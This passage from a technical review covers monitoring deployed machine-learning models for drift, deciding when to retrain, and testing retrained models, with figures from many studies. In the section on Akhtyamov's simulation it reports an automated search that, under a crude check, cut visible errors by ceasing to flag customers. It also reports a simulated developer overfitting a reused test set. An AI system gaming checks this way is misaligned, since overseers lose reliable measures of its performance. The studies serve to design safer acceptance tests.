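The team needs a limit of 5. Compared with a limit of 4, this cuts false alarms by almost two-thirds and delays detection of a shift of one standard deviation by two days. The extra delay is worthwhile because the interval between false alarms grows roughly exponentially with the limit, while the delay grows linearly. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the extra delay is more than 11 days, which may be unacceptable if the shift is doing damage.

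Monitoring fewer features can be better than raising the limit. If the team monitored only the 20 features that matter most to the model, it could use a limit of 3, spend about five hours a week on false alarms and detect a 1σ shift in 6.4 days instead of 10.4. But it would have no warning of changes in the other 180 features.

These figures assume that each day's measurement is independent of the last, which is often untrue of data about customers or patients. In an example by Bourazas, a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive measurements shortened the average interval between false alarms from 200 measurements to 38. An operator who relied on the published table would exceed the planned number of false alarms within weeks. The standard remedy is to predict each value from the previous ones and monitor the prediction errors. Before putting the detector into use, the operator should also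 run it on past stable data and count the warnings.

### Warning only of harmful change

A correct drift warning can still waste the team's time, because a change in the inputs may leave the model's accuracy almost untouched.

Podkopaev and Ramdas give the example of a model that sorts points into two classes. When the class centres are four standard deviations apart and the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, the inputs look very different, but by their formula the model's error rate rises only from about 2% to 3%. When the centres are two standard deviations apart and the share rises from 25% to 75%, the error rate doubles from 13% to 26%. A detector that monitors only inputs would flag both changes.

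How a change looks to a person is also a poor guide to whether it will harm a model. In their test on handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas blurred some images, drew zigzags over others and moved the digit within the frame in others. Moving the digit arguably looks the mildest, but it was the only one of these changes that consistently harmed the model.

They therefore propose to warn only when the error rate has risen by more than a tolerance that the operator chooses. From labelled test data, the software calculates an upper bound U on the model's original error rate. As labels arrive from live use, it keeps updating a lower bound L on the current error rate, and it warns when

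L > U + tolerance.

The lower bound, L, stays valid however often the software checks it, so the probability of any false alarm is at most δ, even over an unlimited period. This guarantee delays warnings somewhat. With 1,000 test cases, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate, so with a tolerance of 5 points, L had to rise 7.5 points above that rate to trigger a warning. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method that the expected delay is shorter when the harm is greater.

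When the data may keep changing, the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas uses the average error rate since monitoring began, so a late decline can be hard to detect after a long good record. If a model is wrong in 10% of its first 10,000 cases and in 20% after that, the average takes another 10,000 cases to reach 15%. They suggest starting a new test at every case and issuing a warning as soon as any of the tests does. This keeps early results from diluting later ones, but it guarantees only a minimum average interval between false alarms, rather than limiting the probability of ever giving one.

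### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes software that compares the model's error on each new case with its errors on a set of earlier cases and records the share of those earlier errors that are larger. If nothing has changed, this share, p, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

The software then bets against that assumption with imaginary money. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each case by 1 + e(p − 0.5), where e is −1, 0 or 1 depending on the direction of the bet. If nothing has changed, the factor averages 1, so the stake doesn't tend to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, so 100 is a suitable limit for a warning. Each case can multiply the stake by at most 1.5, so the stake needs at least 12 cases to grow from 1 to 100, even if accuracy suddenly collapses.

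A second monitor checks only the inputs. If it detects a shift, WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. For example, a hospital that starts to treat more young adults would compare its model's errors mainly with earlier errors on young adults. If the errors no longer look unusual after this adjustment, WATCH gives no warning. If they still do and both monitors have reacted, WATCH diagnoses a covariate shift too extreme to adjust for. If only the error monitor reacts, WATCH diagnoses concept drift.

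On medical spending data with a harmless shift, the unadjusted test gave a warning and the adjusted one did not. Prinster and colleagues also measured how quickly their method, WATCH, detected concept drift, averaging over 200 runs on three datasets. When the chance of ever giving a false alarm was limited to 1%, WATCH needed 116 to 190 cases and the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas needed 537 to 803. The gap narrowed when the researchers instead fixed the average interval between false alarms. WATCH then needed 102 cases against 111 on medical spending and 143 against 193 on superconductors, and the two methods were about equal on bicycle rentals, at 156 against 154. The adjusted and unadjusted tests were equally fast, so the adjustment helps by avoiding needless warnings.

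WATCH is fast partly because it only detects that errors have become unusual, which is easier than testing whether they have risen enough to matter, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do. Because WATCH bets in both directions, a change that made errors smaller could also trigger it. Its diagnosis can be wrong when two changes coincide, as when a competitor draws away the web shop's young customers. WATCH would probably classify this as an extreme covariate shift, and the shop might collect more data on young customers without learning about the competitor.

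### Few or no correct answers

Both methods need labels from live use. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use fewer true labels by having a second model label the remaining cases. The second model makes mistakes, so the software uses the few true labels to correct for them. Suppose the deployed model disagrees with the second model on 12% of the cases without true labels. On the cases with true labels, the deployed model is wrong 15% of the time but disagrees with the second model only 11% of the time. The software adds the 4-point difference to the 12% and estimates an error rate of 16%. This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, but a better second model makes it more precise.

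In the experiments, each time step supplied one case with a true label and 15 without. On images with gradually increasing noise, the error rate passed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined method warned at about step 760 and a method using only true labels at about step 800, while a method using no labels never warned. For a small language model that began to receive harder questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method warned at about step 500 and the method using only true labels at about step 530. These gains are modest, and the researchers accepted a 25% chance of ever giving a false alarm, which many operators would find too high. The questions also had definite right answers, whereas for summaries or advice, somebody would first have to define what counts as an error.

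Methods that use no labels from live use must rely on an assumption, usually that the model's confidence is accurate, which Zhang and colleagues point out is hard to verify. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, instead reproduce the observed change on older data whose correct answers are known, and measure how the model performs there. They treat changes in the population separately from faults in the data. If a merchant has started reporting cents instead of euros, for example, the test can estimate how much the fault reduces accuracy and how much a repair would restore. In experiments with simulated faults on real datasets, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates. But the correct answers come from the older data, so the method would not reveal concept drift.

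An operator who can get even a few labels should try to get them regularly, preferably for a random sample of cases.

### What a usable warning contains

A message that feature 37 has a stability index of 0.23 leaves all the work to the person who receives it. A usable warning states what changed, since when, who is affected and what will happen if nobody acts. For the card issuer, with invented figures, it might read:

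> Since about 3 March, the share of investigated payments that prove to be fraud has fallen from 40% to 34%. Nearly all of the fall comes from hotel payments abroad. As a result, investigators are phoning about 300 honest cardholders a week. Of the last 20 warnings of this kind, 7 were real. If the share reaches 30%, the software will start training a new model, whether or not anyone has replied. The head of fraud analytics is responsible for replying by noon on Thursday.

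The detector can also estimate when a change began. A cumulative-sum test places the start at the first measurement after its running total was last at zero. This estimate can be too early. In one textbook example, it gives the second measurement, although the mean rose at the eighth, and in an example by Bourazas, it gives the eighth instead of the eleventh. The warning should therefore present the start date as approximate, especially if people will use it to decide which past decisions to review.

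The software has to measure each group separately to find out who is affected. Each group adds another test, so in a search through hundreds of merchants or hospital wards, some unaffected ones will look affected by chance. It is safer to choose a short list of groups beforehand and report the number of cases in each.

Readers can use the track record of earlier warnings to judge how seriously to take a new one, so the team needs to record the outcome of every investigation, including those that found nothing. The same records show whether the warning budget is realistic.

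Dai and colleagues would allow a system more autonomy only where each safety requirement has a measurable signal, an action fixed in advance and a named owner for escalation. The fixed action matters most when the owner is unavailable. Keeping the current version of a fraud model for another day may be harmless. But if a sepsis model has started to miss patients, the hospital should fall back on its ordinary checks, and the warning should include the time of the switch.

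## When the system should start retraining

A drift warning can mean that a data feed has broken, that something temporary has happened, or that customers or criminals have permanently changed their behaviour. Retraining reliably helps only with a lasting change. A broken feed needs repair. If a strike strands thousands of travellers for a weekend, spending will be back to normal before the labels arrive, and a model trained on that weekend would learn a pattern that no longer exists.

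### Finding the cause first

Most software responds to drift the same way every time, usually by retraining, without diagnosing the cause. *Self-Healing Machine Learning* (Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2024) made the early case for diagnosing first. In its example, a faulty sensor makes 80% of the labels in one batch meaningless, so retraining on that batch is worse than doing nothing. The proposed system monitors the model, estimates the probability of each possible cause, chooses remedies that suit the likely causes, and tests those remedies before applying one.

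In their prototype, a large language model makes the diagnosis from summary statistics of the data before and after the change. In one case it proposed data-entry errors as the cause, because the lowest insulin value in a diabetes dataset had become negative. The software then tries several remedies on recent labelled data and applies the best one only if it works better than leaving the model unchanged.

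Rauba and colleagues tested the prototype on simulated diabetes data. They changed the relation between patients' features and the disease, and at the same time corrupted 5% of the values in some columns. With two corrupted columns, the old model was right 44% of the time, a model retrained on the new data 70%, and the prototype's repaired model 93%. With eight corrupted columns, the retrained model was right 50% of the time and the prototype's 68%. Part of this advantage probably comes from cleaning the data, which the standard methods in the comparison did not do. A simple range check would also have caught the negative insulin value. In a separate test, the prototype diagnosed faults less accurately as they became less obvious.

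Simple checks have the same weakness. Sadeghian and colleagues' software looks for features whose average or spread jumps, values that freeze, and missing data. It caught 99.9% of the bad records in a test with crude corruption. It caught only 0.5% in a second test, in which the researchers changed the units in some records and deleted a few values, although these changes raised the model's error rate by 4.1 percentage points. A single merchant's switch from euros to cents could also get past such checks.

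A temporary change can also end before the system has finished adapting to it. Sadeghian and colleagues tested their system on a stream of weather data, switching the correct answers back and forth every 2,253 cases. The system's full cycle of retraining and testing takes almost three times as long. In 25 of 30 runs, it did worse than a system that never retrained.

Later work has mostly extended the idea of diagnosing a failure before retraining, with little new testing. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, compares correcting a model without knowing what went wrong to treating a patient without a diagnosis. Eshun, Murage and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines*, sort failures into six classes: bad data, changed table formats, changes at the source, infrastructure faults, scheduling faults and problems with the model itself. Retraining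 is a natural remedy only for the last class. In their design, fixed rules handle known failures, a language model investigates the rest, and a policy check determines whether a person must approve the repair. They have not tested the design, but some commercial products already work similarly. In mid-2026, Databricks, a data-platform company, released a preview of an agent that investigates failures, tries out fixes on a copy of the data and applies them once a user approves.

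Caution before retraining also has a drawback. In a test on electricity data, Sadeghian and colleagues' system retrained twice before the real change arrived, while one that retrained at every drift signal did so 17 times. Yet when a retraining was counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, retraining on a fixed schedule or at every signal gave the best results on all 13 of their data streams. Needless retraining does little harm if the burden of each retraining is very small, so an operator has to know how large that burden is.

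### What a retraining costs and what it can save

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put the two costs into one formula. Over T periods, the operator wants to minimise

C = α × r + (E₁ + E₂ + … + E_T)

where r is the number of retrainings and Eₜ is the error rate, in period t, of the most recently trained model. The cost ratio α puts both parts into the same units:

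α = cost of one retraining / (cost of one mistake × predictions per period)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a retraining costs €10,000 including staff time, a mistake costs €5, and the model handles 4,000 cases a week. Then α = 10,000 / (5 × 4,000) = 0.5. The new model has to lower the error rate by an average of five percentage points to recover the cost of retraining over ten weeks.

The formula also gives a quick test of whether retraining is worth considering at all. Let L be the most that the error rate can differ, in any period, between two models trained one period apart. Regol and colleagues compare the cost of one more retraining with the most it could save, and conclude that the best number of retrainings, r*, satisfies

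r* ≤ T − √(α/L)

With T = 10, L = 0.01 and α = 0.5, the square root is about 7.1, so the limit is 2.9 and the operator should retrain at most twice. If α rises to 1, the square root is 10 and the limit is zero, so the operator should not retrain at all.

This is only a loose upper limit. A model trained in period s can be at most s × 0.01 better than the original, and it serves for 11 − s periods, so a single retraining saves at most s × (11 − s) × 0.01. The most it can save is 0.30, in the fifth or sixth period. A second retraining would raise the total to at most 0.40. At α = 0.5, even one retraining therefore costs more than it can save, although the formula permits two. On one of the researchers' synthetic datasets, the best schedule contained no retraining once α reached about 0.5, but their limit still allowed retraining until α reached 0.96. L is also hard to know in advance, and in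 that example they took it from the data afterwards.

For actual decisions, they forecast the error rates instead. They fit a simple regression to the record of a few past models, using when each was trained, when it was tested, the gap between the two, and how much the inputs had shifted. The regression predicts a range of error rates for the current model and for future models. At each period, the method compares the total future cost of retraining now with that of waiting, and it retrains only if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower for retraining. Using this pessimistic figure guards against errors in forecasts based on very little data (21 past measurements in most tests).

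The electricity data show how the method responds to cost. The last row is the best possible schedule, calculated with knowledge of the future:

| Method | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Total cost at α = 0.1 | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Total cost at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain when ADWIN detects drift | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Forecasting method | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Best possible schedule | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0.0 | 2.68 |

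The drift detector doesn't adjust to the cost of retraining. The forecasting method does, but when that cost is low it still retrains less than half as often as it should. Averaged over a range of retraining costs, the forecasting method had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets and was a close second on the other, which covered flight delays. On a dataset of game reviews with irregular trends, at low values of α, it retrained about the right number of times but at the wrong moments, and simpler methods did better.

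*When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, three of whose researchers worked at the payment company Cash App, says a team needs only a rough estimate of α and some records of past performance. On the one dataset where the researchers tested wrong values of α, only a large error raised the total cost by more than 1%. But α also depends on a judgement about how much harm a mistake does. Using a single cost per mistake treats a missed sepsis case the same as a false alarm, so a hospital would have to set a separate cost for each before using the formula.

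### Fixed schedules against triggers

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) tested common retraining rules in 3,933 simulated runs, each allowing 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. One policy spread the retrainings evenly over the run. Another retrained when the error rate over recent cases crossed a limit, and a third retrained when the ADWIN algorithm detected a change in the errors. A fourth never retrained. The data were synthetic streams, network traffic records that included attacks, and consumer loan records. The correct answers changed abruptly, gradually or back and forth.

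Dasari also varied whether the model learned a little from every new case between retrainings or stayed frozen. The table gives the average accuracy after the drift began:

| Data | Between retrainings | Fixed schedule | Error limit | ADWIN | Never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Learns from each case | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.2% | 77.4% |
| Network attacks | Learns from each case | 95.7% | 96.2% | 96.1% | 96.0% |
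| Loans | Learns from each case | 70.2% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Synthetic | Frozen | 65.8% | 61.1% | 58.1% | 50.5% |
| Network attacks | Frozen | 84.4% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 28.7% |
| Loans | Frozen | 70.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 48.9% |

The retraining policy made a practical difference in 44 of 54 comparisons when the model was frozen, but in none of 54 when the model learned from every case. With the frozen model, the fixed schedule had the best average on all three kinds of data. On the synthetic data, the schedule beat the error limit by 8.6 points after abrupt drift and 9.8 after gradual drift. The error limit did better only when the correct answers kept switching back and forth, and its 4.1-point lead there could be chance.

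The error limit did badly because it wasted retrainings on noise. With a frozen model, it used 66% to 77% of them before the drift. In the runs with abrupt drift and the shortest delays, it used an average of 11.7 before the drift. That was the average of the three budgets, so none were left when the drift began.

The low limit probably explains much of this. The normal error rate was 23.8%, and the policy retrained when the rate over the last 200 cases exceeded 27%. With 200 cases, the standard deviation from chance alone is about three points, so the limit was only about one standard deviation above normal. A control chart would set it at three. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a sensitive trigger with a small budget than against triggers in general. The schedule also had an advantage because it was based on the known length of each run.

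ADWIN had the opposite problem. With a frozen model and gradual drift, it used only 30% of its budget, because errors rose too slowly to create a clear difference between older and newer cases. But on a dataset of card payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent, it used up its budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations. Dasari left that dataset out of the main experiment because the changes in its inputs did not consistently make the model worse.

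Delay can also reduce the number of retrainings without anyone noticing. In a run of 10,000 cases with 20 planned retrainings, one is due every 500 cases. If training takes 500 cases and release another 20, the first new model goes live at case 1,020. The system cannot start a second retraining while the first is under way, so it skips the one due at case 1,000 and next retrains at 1,500. If this pattern continues, the system starts only 10 of the 20 planned retrainings. An operator can avoid this by keeping the combined time for training and release shorter than the interval between planned retrainings.

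Oddly, the same delay improved the error limit's accuracy after abrupt drift, from 49.3% to 71.7%. It blocked many of the needless early retrainings, which left some available for later. A minimum interval between retrainings would have the same benefit without slowing the release.

The experiment used a simple linear model and supplied the correct answer immediately after each prediction. A card issuer whose labels take ten days or a month to arrive cannot learn from every payment as it happens, so the strongest result, that the policy doesn't matter, may not apply to it. Large neural networks may also respond differently to small updates. An operator who wants to approve each change will usually keep the model frozen between retrainings, so the schedule is a sensible default.

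*A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining* (Katalay, Dimandja and Masakuna, 2025) found a more favourable result for triggers. Its software combines several drift measures and the change in accuracy into one score, and retrains when the score crosses a limit. On average across seven datasets, the software retrained 1.4 times compared with three times for a fixed schedule, matched the schedule's 75% accuracy, and cost about a third less. But the paper did not test a schedule with only one or two retrainings, which might have done equally well.

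### Policies that learn when to retrain

*Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* does include a schedule with the same number of updates. Its software, DARE, learns from experience whether to update a model or wait. After each batch of 200 cases, it estimates the reward for each option from the current drift and performance figures, adds a bonus for options it has rarely tried in similar conditions, and picks the option with the higher total. The reward rises when performance improves and falls with computing time and with every update. There is also a small reward for waiting when drift is low.

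The main test was predicting which flights would arrive more than 15 minutes late. The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines the share of late flights that a model finds with the share of its predicted delays that are correct. DARE updated the model after 1.6% of the batches and scored 0.207. A schedule that updated it after every tenth batch scored 0.172, and a drift limit that triggered updates after 11.5% of batches scored 0.155. A schedule that updated the model as often as DARE did also scored lower than DARE, so the timing of updates seemed to matter as well as their number. When the labels arrived up to ten batches late, DARE made slightly fewer updates and its score did not fall.

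These scores are weak evidence, because the underlying model was barely better than guessing, and a policy that improves such a model may not improve a good one. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so a program that predicted a delay for every flight would score about 0.30, higher than any of the policies did.

In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded DARE for accuracy instead of F1. It made 169 updates instead of 8, and F1 fell from 0.229 to 0.181. Accuracy is a poor goal here because a model can be right 82.5% of the time by never predicting a delay. People should therefore choose the reward, and review it when the number of updates changes sharply.

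### Which retrainings can start without a person

The software can safely start a training run automatically if the new data have passed their checks, the run produces only a candidate model, and there is a fixed budget and a minimum interval between runs. The software also needs to keep the earlier training data and model so that people can undo the effect of a bad batch. Under these conditions, a needless run wastes money but harms no customer. The budget should include the work of reviewing candidates, which may cost more than the computing.

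Review time also adds to the delay that Dasari measured. If training takes one day and a manager takes seven to approve the result, a weekly schedule produces a new model only every two weeks.

Repeated triggers suggest that retraining isn't solving the problem. If the software starts a needless retraining at random once every 100 days on average when data is stable, the chance that two more follow within two weeks of the first is less than 1%. A third trigger in that time probably means that a fault persists, conditions are changing faster than the system can adapt, or the trigger itself no longer works properly. The software should then stop retraining and escalate the matter to a named person, with the dates of the triggers and the results of the data checks.

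Some other patterns deserve the same treatment:

- Two candidates in a row fail their tests.
- The software has used half of the year's retrainings in the first three months.
- The data are still faulty when a block on retraining reaches its time limit.
- Accuracy has fallen but no trigger has fired, as can happen with ADWIN during gradual drift.

The last case is a reason to combine a trigger with a slow fixed schedule. Dasari suggests this combination for future work but did not test it. The schedule would limit how long a missed change could go unaddressed, and the trigger could respond to sudden changes between scheduled retrainings.

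All these experiments used tasks with definite correct answers, and most of the models were small. Regol and colleagues expect α to be high for large language models and wherever a new version needs extensive validation, so starting retraining automatically makes less sense in those cases. For a system that summarises letters, a person has to grade a sample of the summaries before either an error limit or the cost formula can be used.

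## Testing a retrained model before it replaces the old one

Retraining can improve a model for one group of people and damage it for another. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained software to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then retrained it on 5,000 images from another. They tried all six pairings of three hospitals. On average, retraining raised the AUC (where 0.5 is no better than guessing) by 0.075 at the new hospital and lowered it by 0.176 at the original one. In the worst case, the AUC at the original hospital fell from 0.878 to 0.610. An operator who tested each retrained model only on the new hospital's patients would have seen all six improve. The retraining used only the new hospital's images, and mixing in some of the old ones would probably have limited the damage.

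An acceptance test has to check that the retrained model really improves whatever the operator wanted to fix and is not seriously worse elsewhere.

### A rule with two parts

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) expresses both demands as a formula. The paper simulates a lender whose software flags customers for a compliance check, for instance because a part-owner of the business is on an official list. The changes being tested are edits to the instructions and rules around a fixed model, but the formula would also work for a retrained model.

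The current version and the candidate both process the same past cases, for which the right answers are known. The first part of the rule uses only the n cases in which the error that prompted the change is possible. If the problem is false alarms, these are the customers whom the software should not flag. Let b be the number of cases that the current version gets wrong and the candidate gets right, and c the number for which the reverse is true. The improvement g and its variance v are

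g = (b − c) / n

v = (b + c) / n² − (b − c)² / n³

and the candidate passes the first part if g − 1.96 × √v is above zero. To pass the second part, it may get wrong at most 0.5% of all the cases, of any kind, that the current version got right.

Suppose that of 400 relevant cases, 30 are newly right and 12 are newly wrong. The improvement is 18 / 400, or 4.5 percentage points, and √v is about 1.6 points. The lower bound is 4.5 − 3.1 = 1.4 points, so the candidate passes the first part. If those 12 cases are the only new errors, whether it passes the second part depends on how many cases the old model got right. If that number is 3,000, the loss is 0.4% and the candidate passes, but if it is 2,000, the loss is 0.6% and the candidate fails.

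Testing both versions on the same cases makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose the current version was wrong on 60 of 400 cases and the candidate on 42, an improvement of 4.5 percentage points. That exceeds the uncertainty of 3.1 points, so the candidate passes. If each version had handled a separate group of 400 cases, the uncertainty would have been 4.6 points and the same improvement would have failed.

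The first part requires statistical evidence of a gain, but the second compares the observed loss with the limit without allowing for chance. With 12 new errors in 3,000 cases, the true rate could easily be 0.65%, which is over the limit. The second part also counts all cases equally, so the 15 new errors it allows in 3,000 could all be in one rare and serious kind of case. An operator who cares about such a group has to set a separate limit for it.

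### What the rule let through and what it blocked

Akhtyamov tested the rule in 90 simulated runs. In each run, a regulator reinterpreted a requirement, which made the software suddenly flag too many customers, and a search program proposed repairs. The system accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of the 144 increased errors on past cases held back from the test.

For comparison, the same system ran with a cruder check, which accepted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. Of the 550 changes it accepted, 309 increased errors on the held-back cases. This happened because analysts in the simulation review every flagged customer but only 5% of the cleared ones, so they see every false alarm but few of the misses. The easiest way to reduce visible errors was therefore to stop flagging people. In 49 of the 90 runs, the software ended up missing more than 10% of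 the customers it should have flagged. In one set of ten runs, it missed an average of 79.7%, while its false-alarm rate looked ideal. The card issuer's investigators also check unevenly, so a test based on their verdicts alone would favour lenient models.

One rejected proposal shows why the second part is needed. The search program produced a change that would stop the software from treating a match with an official list as a reason to flag someone. Among 4,561 customers whom the software should have cleared, the change removed 287 false alarms and added 4, so it passed the first part easily. But it would have cleared many listed owners, turning 864 of 6,696 correct answers (12.9%) into errors.

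The absence of harmful changes is weaker evidence than it sounds, as Akhtyamov acknowledges, and it is less informative than the contrast with the cruder check. The held-back cases come from the same simulated stream as the test cases, so a change that passes on one half will almost always pass on the other. The proposals also came from a fixed list that included the correct repair, whereas a language model could propose anything.

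The rule also blocked some correct changes. The simulated software makes a random mistake in 2% of cases, so when a large correct change alters many answers, some of the new answers are wrong by chance and count as losses. Under the most demanding reinterpretation, which required a different way of calculating ownership, the rule rejected the exactly correct version 24 times. In five of ten runs the system never adopted it, and false alarms stayed at 18.1% on average across all ten, against 2.1% for the correct version. Raising the tolerance from 0.5% to 1% fixed all ten runs and let no harmful change through. Akhtyamov's next revision will scale the tolerance to the random error expected in the cases a change affects.

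The test also depends on a person. After a reinterpretation, the recorded answers to past cases are out of date. When Akhtyamov left them unchanged, the rule rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the exactly correct one, which came up 470 times. Judged by the old answers, a correct repair looks like new errors. Somebody in the compliance department has to write the new requirement as code, which the software then uses to relabel the old cases. If that person makes a mistake, the test will approve changes that follow the mistake.

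Relabelling works here because the requirement can be written down. It doesn't help when fraudsters have just changed their methods, because nobody can specify the new ones. After that kind of concept drift, old payments are still labelled correctly but no longer represent the current risk. A candidate model that has learned to flag small purchases at online grocers, for example, will do badly on last year's honest ones, so the issuer needs recent cases to test it.

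### How much gain to demand and how much loss to allow

Many teams accept a new model whenever its score goes up. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured how often this goes wrong by testing accepted updates on a large set of held-out cases, across several collections of datasets. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the model they replaced. These false improvements were most common among small gains, making up 38% to 64% of the updates that had gained half a percentage point or less, compared with at most 4% of those that had gained more than two points.

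The main cause is selection. The software in these tests chose the best of 173 candidate settings and then judged it on the same data, but the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. Sunaryono's remedy is to split the data into three parts, choose a candidate on two of them, judge it on the third, and rotate until each part has been used for judging. The software accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain (the 5th percentile over 20,000 random resamples) exceeds half a point. This reduced false improvements to at most 1.7% of accepted updates, and to none in 12 clinical tasks. The updates were mostly changes to cut-offs and mixtures of models, so the percentages may differ for full retraining, but the selection effect will remain.

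Tests vary widely in how much loss of accuracy they tolerate. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) describes a document-sorting system that allows none. The system tests every retrained candidate on a small, permanent set of examples never used for training, and any drop in accuracy, either overall or on the most important categories, blocks automatic release. A candidate that passes and improves enough goes live automatically, and the others wait for a person to review them. With such a small set, whether a candidate meets the zero-loss rule depends mostly on chance. If a candidate is exactly as good as the current model and they differ on a handful of examples, it will score lower almost half the time. People would then review many harmless candidates, which is manageable for a monthly update but less so for a daily one.

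### Fibresolve version 2

Fibresolve, a medical product already on the market, had a much wider tolerance. It reads chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the software falls back on version 1 if any of these is missing. IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve, introduced the change under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

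In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions of the software on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. Specificity here is the share of the 217 patients without IPF whom the software correctly cleared.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
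| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The non-inferiority margin was 10 points on each measure. Version 2 passed this test for serious loss, because the lower ends of both intervals are far above −10. But both intervals include zero, so the study does not establish an improvement.

The published figures allow a closer look. The two versions disagreed on about 10 patients, and version 2 must have been right about 8 of them. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that favourable would occur about 5% of the time, which is suggestive at best. (The published significance test gives p = 1.00, but it appears to compare only how many patients each version labelled as having IPF, which was 63 for both.)

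The margin deserves more scrutiny than the result. Version 1 found 34 of the 83 patients with IPF, and a loss of 10 points would mean missing about 8 of those 34. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say that the plan fixed the margin in advance and tied it to the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. For sensitivity, that was 31.0%, ten points below the measured 41.0%. With this method, a smaller first study would have allowed a looser margin, because fewer patients would have produced a wider interval. It would be better to base the margin on a clinical judgement about how many extra missed patients are acceptable in return for the update.

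The research team includes IMVARIA staff, and the model's design and training details are proprietary. The company had already validated version 1 on the same 300 patients. Reusing them allows a precise comparison, and one reuse probably does little harm, but the study cannot show how version 2 performs at hospitals outside the original two.

### Small losses that add up

When each newly approved model becomes the reference for the next test, small losses in performance can add up, as they would have for AEGIS's brain-tumour models. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which each new drug only had to be nearly as good as the last.

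Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated 200 rounds of proposed model updates. To be approved, a candidate had to be better on sensitivity or specificity and at most 5 percentage points worse on the other. Each candidate was 1.25 points better on one measure and 2.5 points worse on the other, with the measure that improved alternating between candidates. When candidates were compared only with the latest approved model, the system made about nine replacements. Sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 and specificity from 0.787 to 0.719, even though each replacement had improved one of them. When candidates had to pass the same test against every previously approved model, the system made about one replacement and both measures stayed near 0.78.

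A permanent comparison with the original model also stopped the decline in that simulation, but it works less well when the original is poor. In a second simulation, the first model scored about 0.70 on both measures, and the candidates improved for a while before alternating between decline and recovery. When candidates were compared only with the original, the system lost much of its gain and finished at 0.749. It finished at 0.799 when they were compared with all earlier approved models. An operator should therefore keep the original as a permanent reference and also compare each candidate with the best model approved since.

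The stricter policy did little harm to good candidates. When the simulated developer kept retraining on more data, both policies finished at about 0.95, though the stricter one approved the improvements somewhat later. Even so, Feng and colleagues doubt that any automatic policy can protect against bad approvals indefinitely without blocking too many good ones. They suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to the automatic test.

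References can become obsolete, for example when a hospital replaces a measuring device. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) treats a change of reference as a decision that needs its own test. The new reference may be worse than the old one by no more than a set tolerance, which is added to a running total. If candidates may be 2 points worse than the reference, and the operator has changed the reference three times with a tolerance of 1 point each, the model in use can be at most 2 + 3 × 1 = 5 points worse than the original reference. This limit holds only while the measure and the population stay the same, and even then only with high probability, since each test can err.

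*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a different safeguard for a small language model that helps create its own training material. The software keeps the test set from every earlier release, and a candidate may lose at most 5 points on any of them. A check with no measured result counts as a failure. This protects old skills, but losses can still add up if the software measures each drop from the previous release rather than from a fixed score.

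### Wearing out a test set

A test set becomes less useful each time its results influence the next candidate model. Even an honest developer who sees that one change scored well and another badly will propose more of the first kind, and gradually fit the model to the quirks of those test cases.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), a study with several FDA co-authors, simulated a developer who exploits the test. The test set had 100 cases, and the developer submitted 50 changes. The starting model was already the best possible, so every approval was a mistake. When each change was judged by an ordinary significance test at the 10% level, the system approved at least one worse model in 75% of simulations. By the end, the reported AUC had risen by at least 0.02, while the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

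One remedy is to tell the developer only whether each change passed, never the score, and to have all the tests share one error budget, which keeps the chance of any wrong approval at 10%. The simplest way to share the budget is the Bonferroni correction, which here divides it equally among all possible sequences of results, but this also blocks good changes. In a simulation with an honest developer and 15 tests, equal division approved two changes on average. A method that carries a successful test's unused budget over to later tests and accounts for the similarity between successive models approved an average of 5.5.

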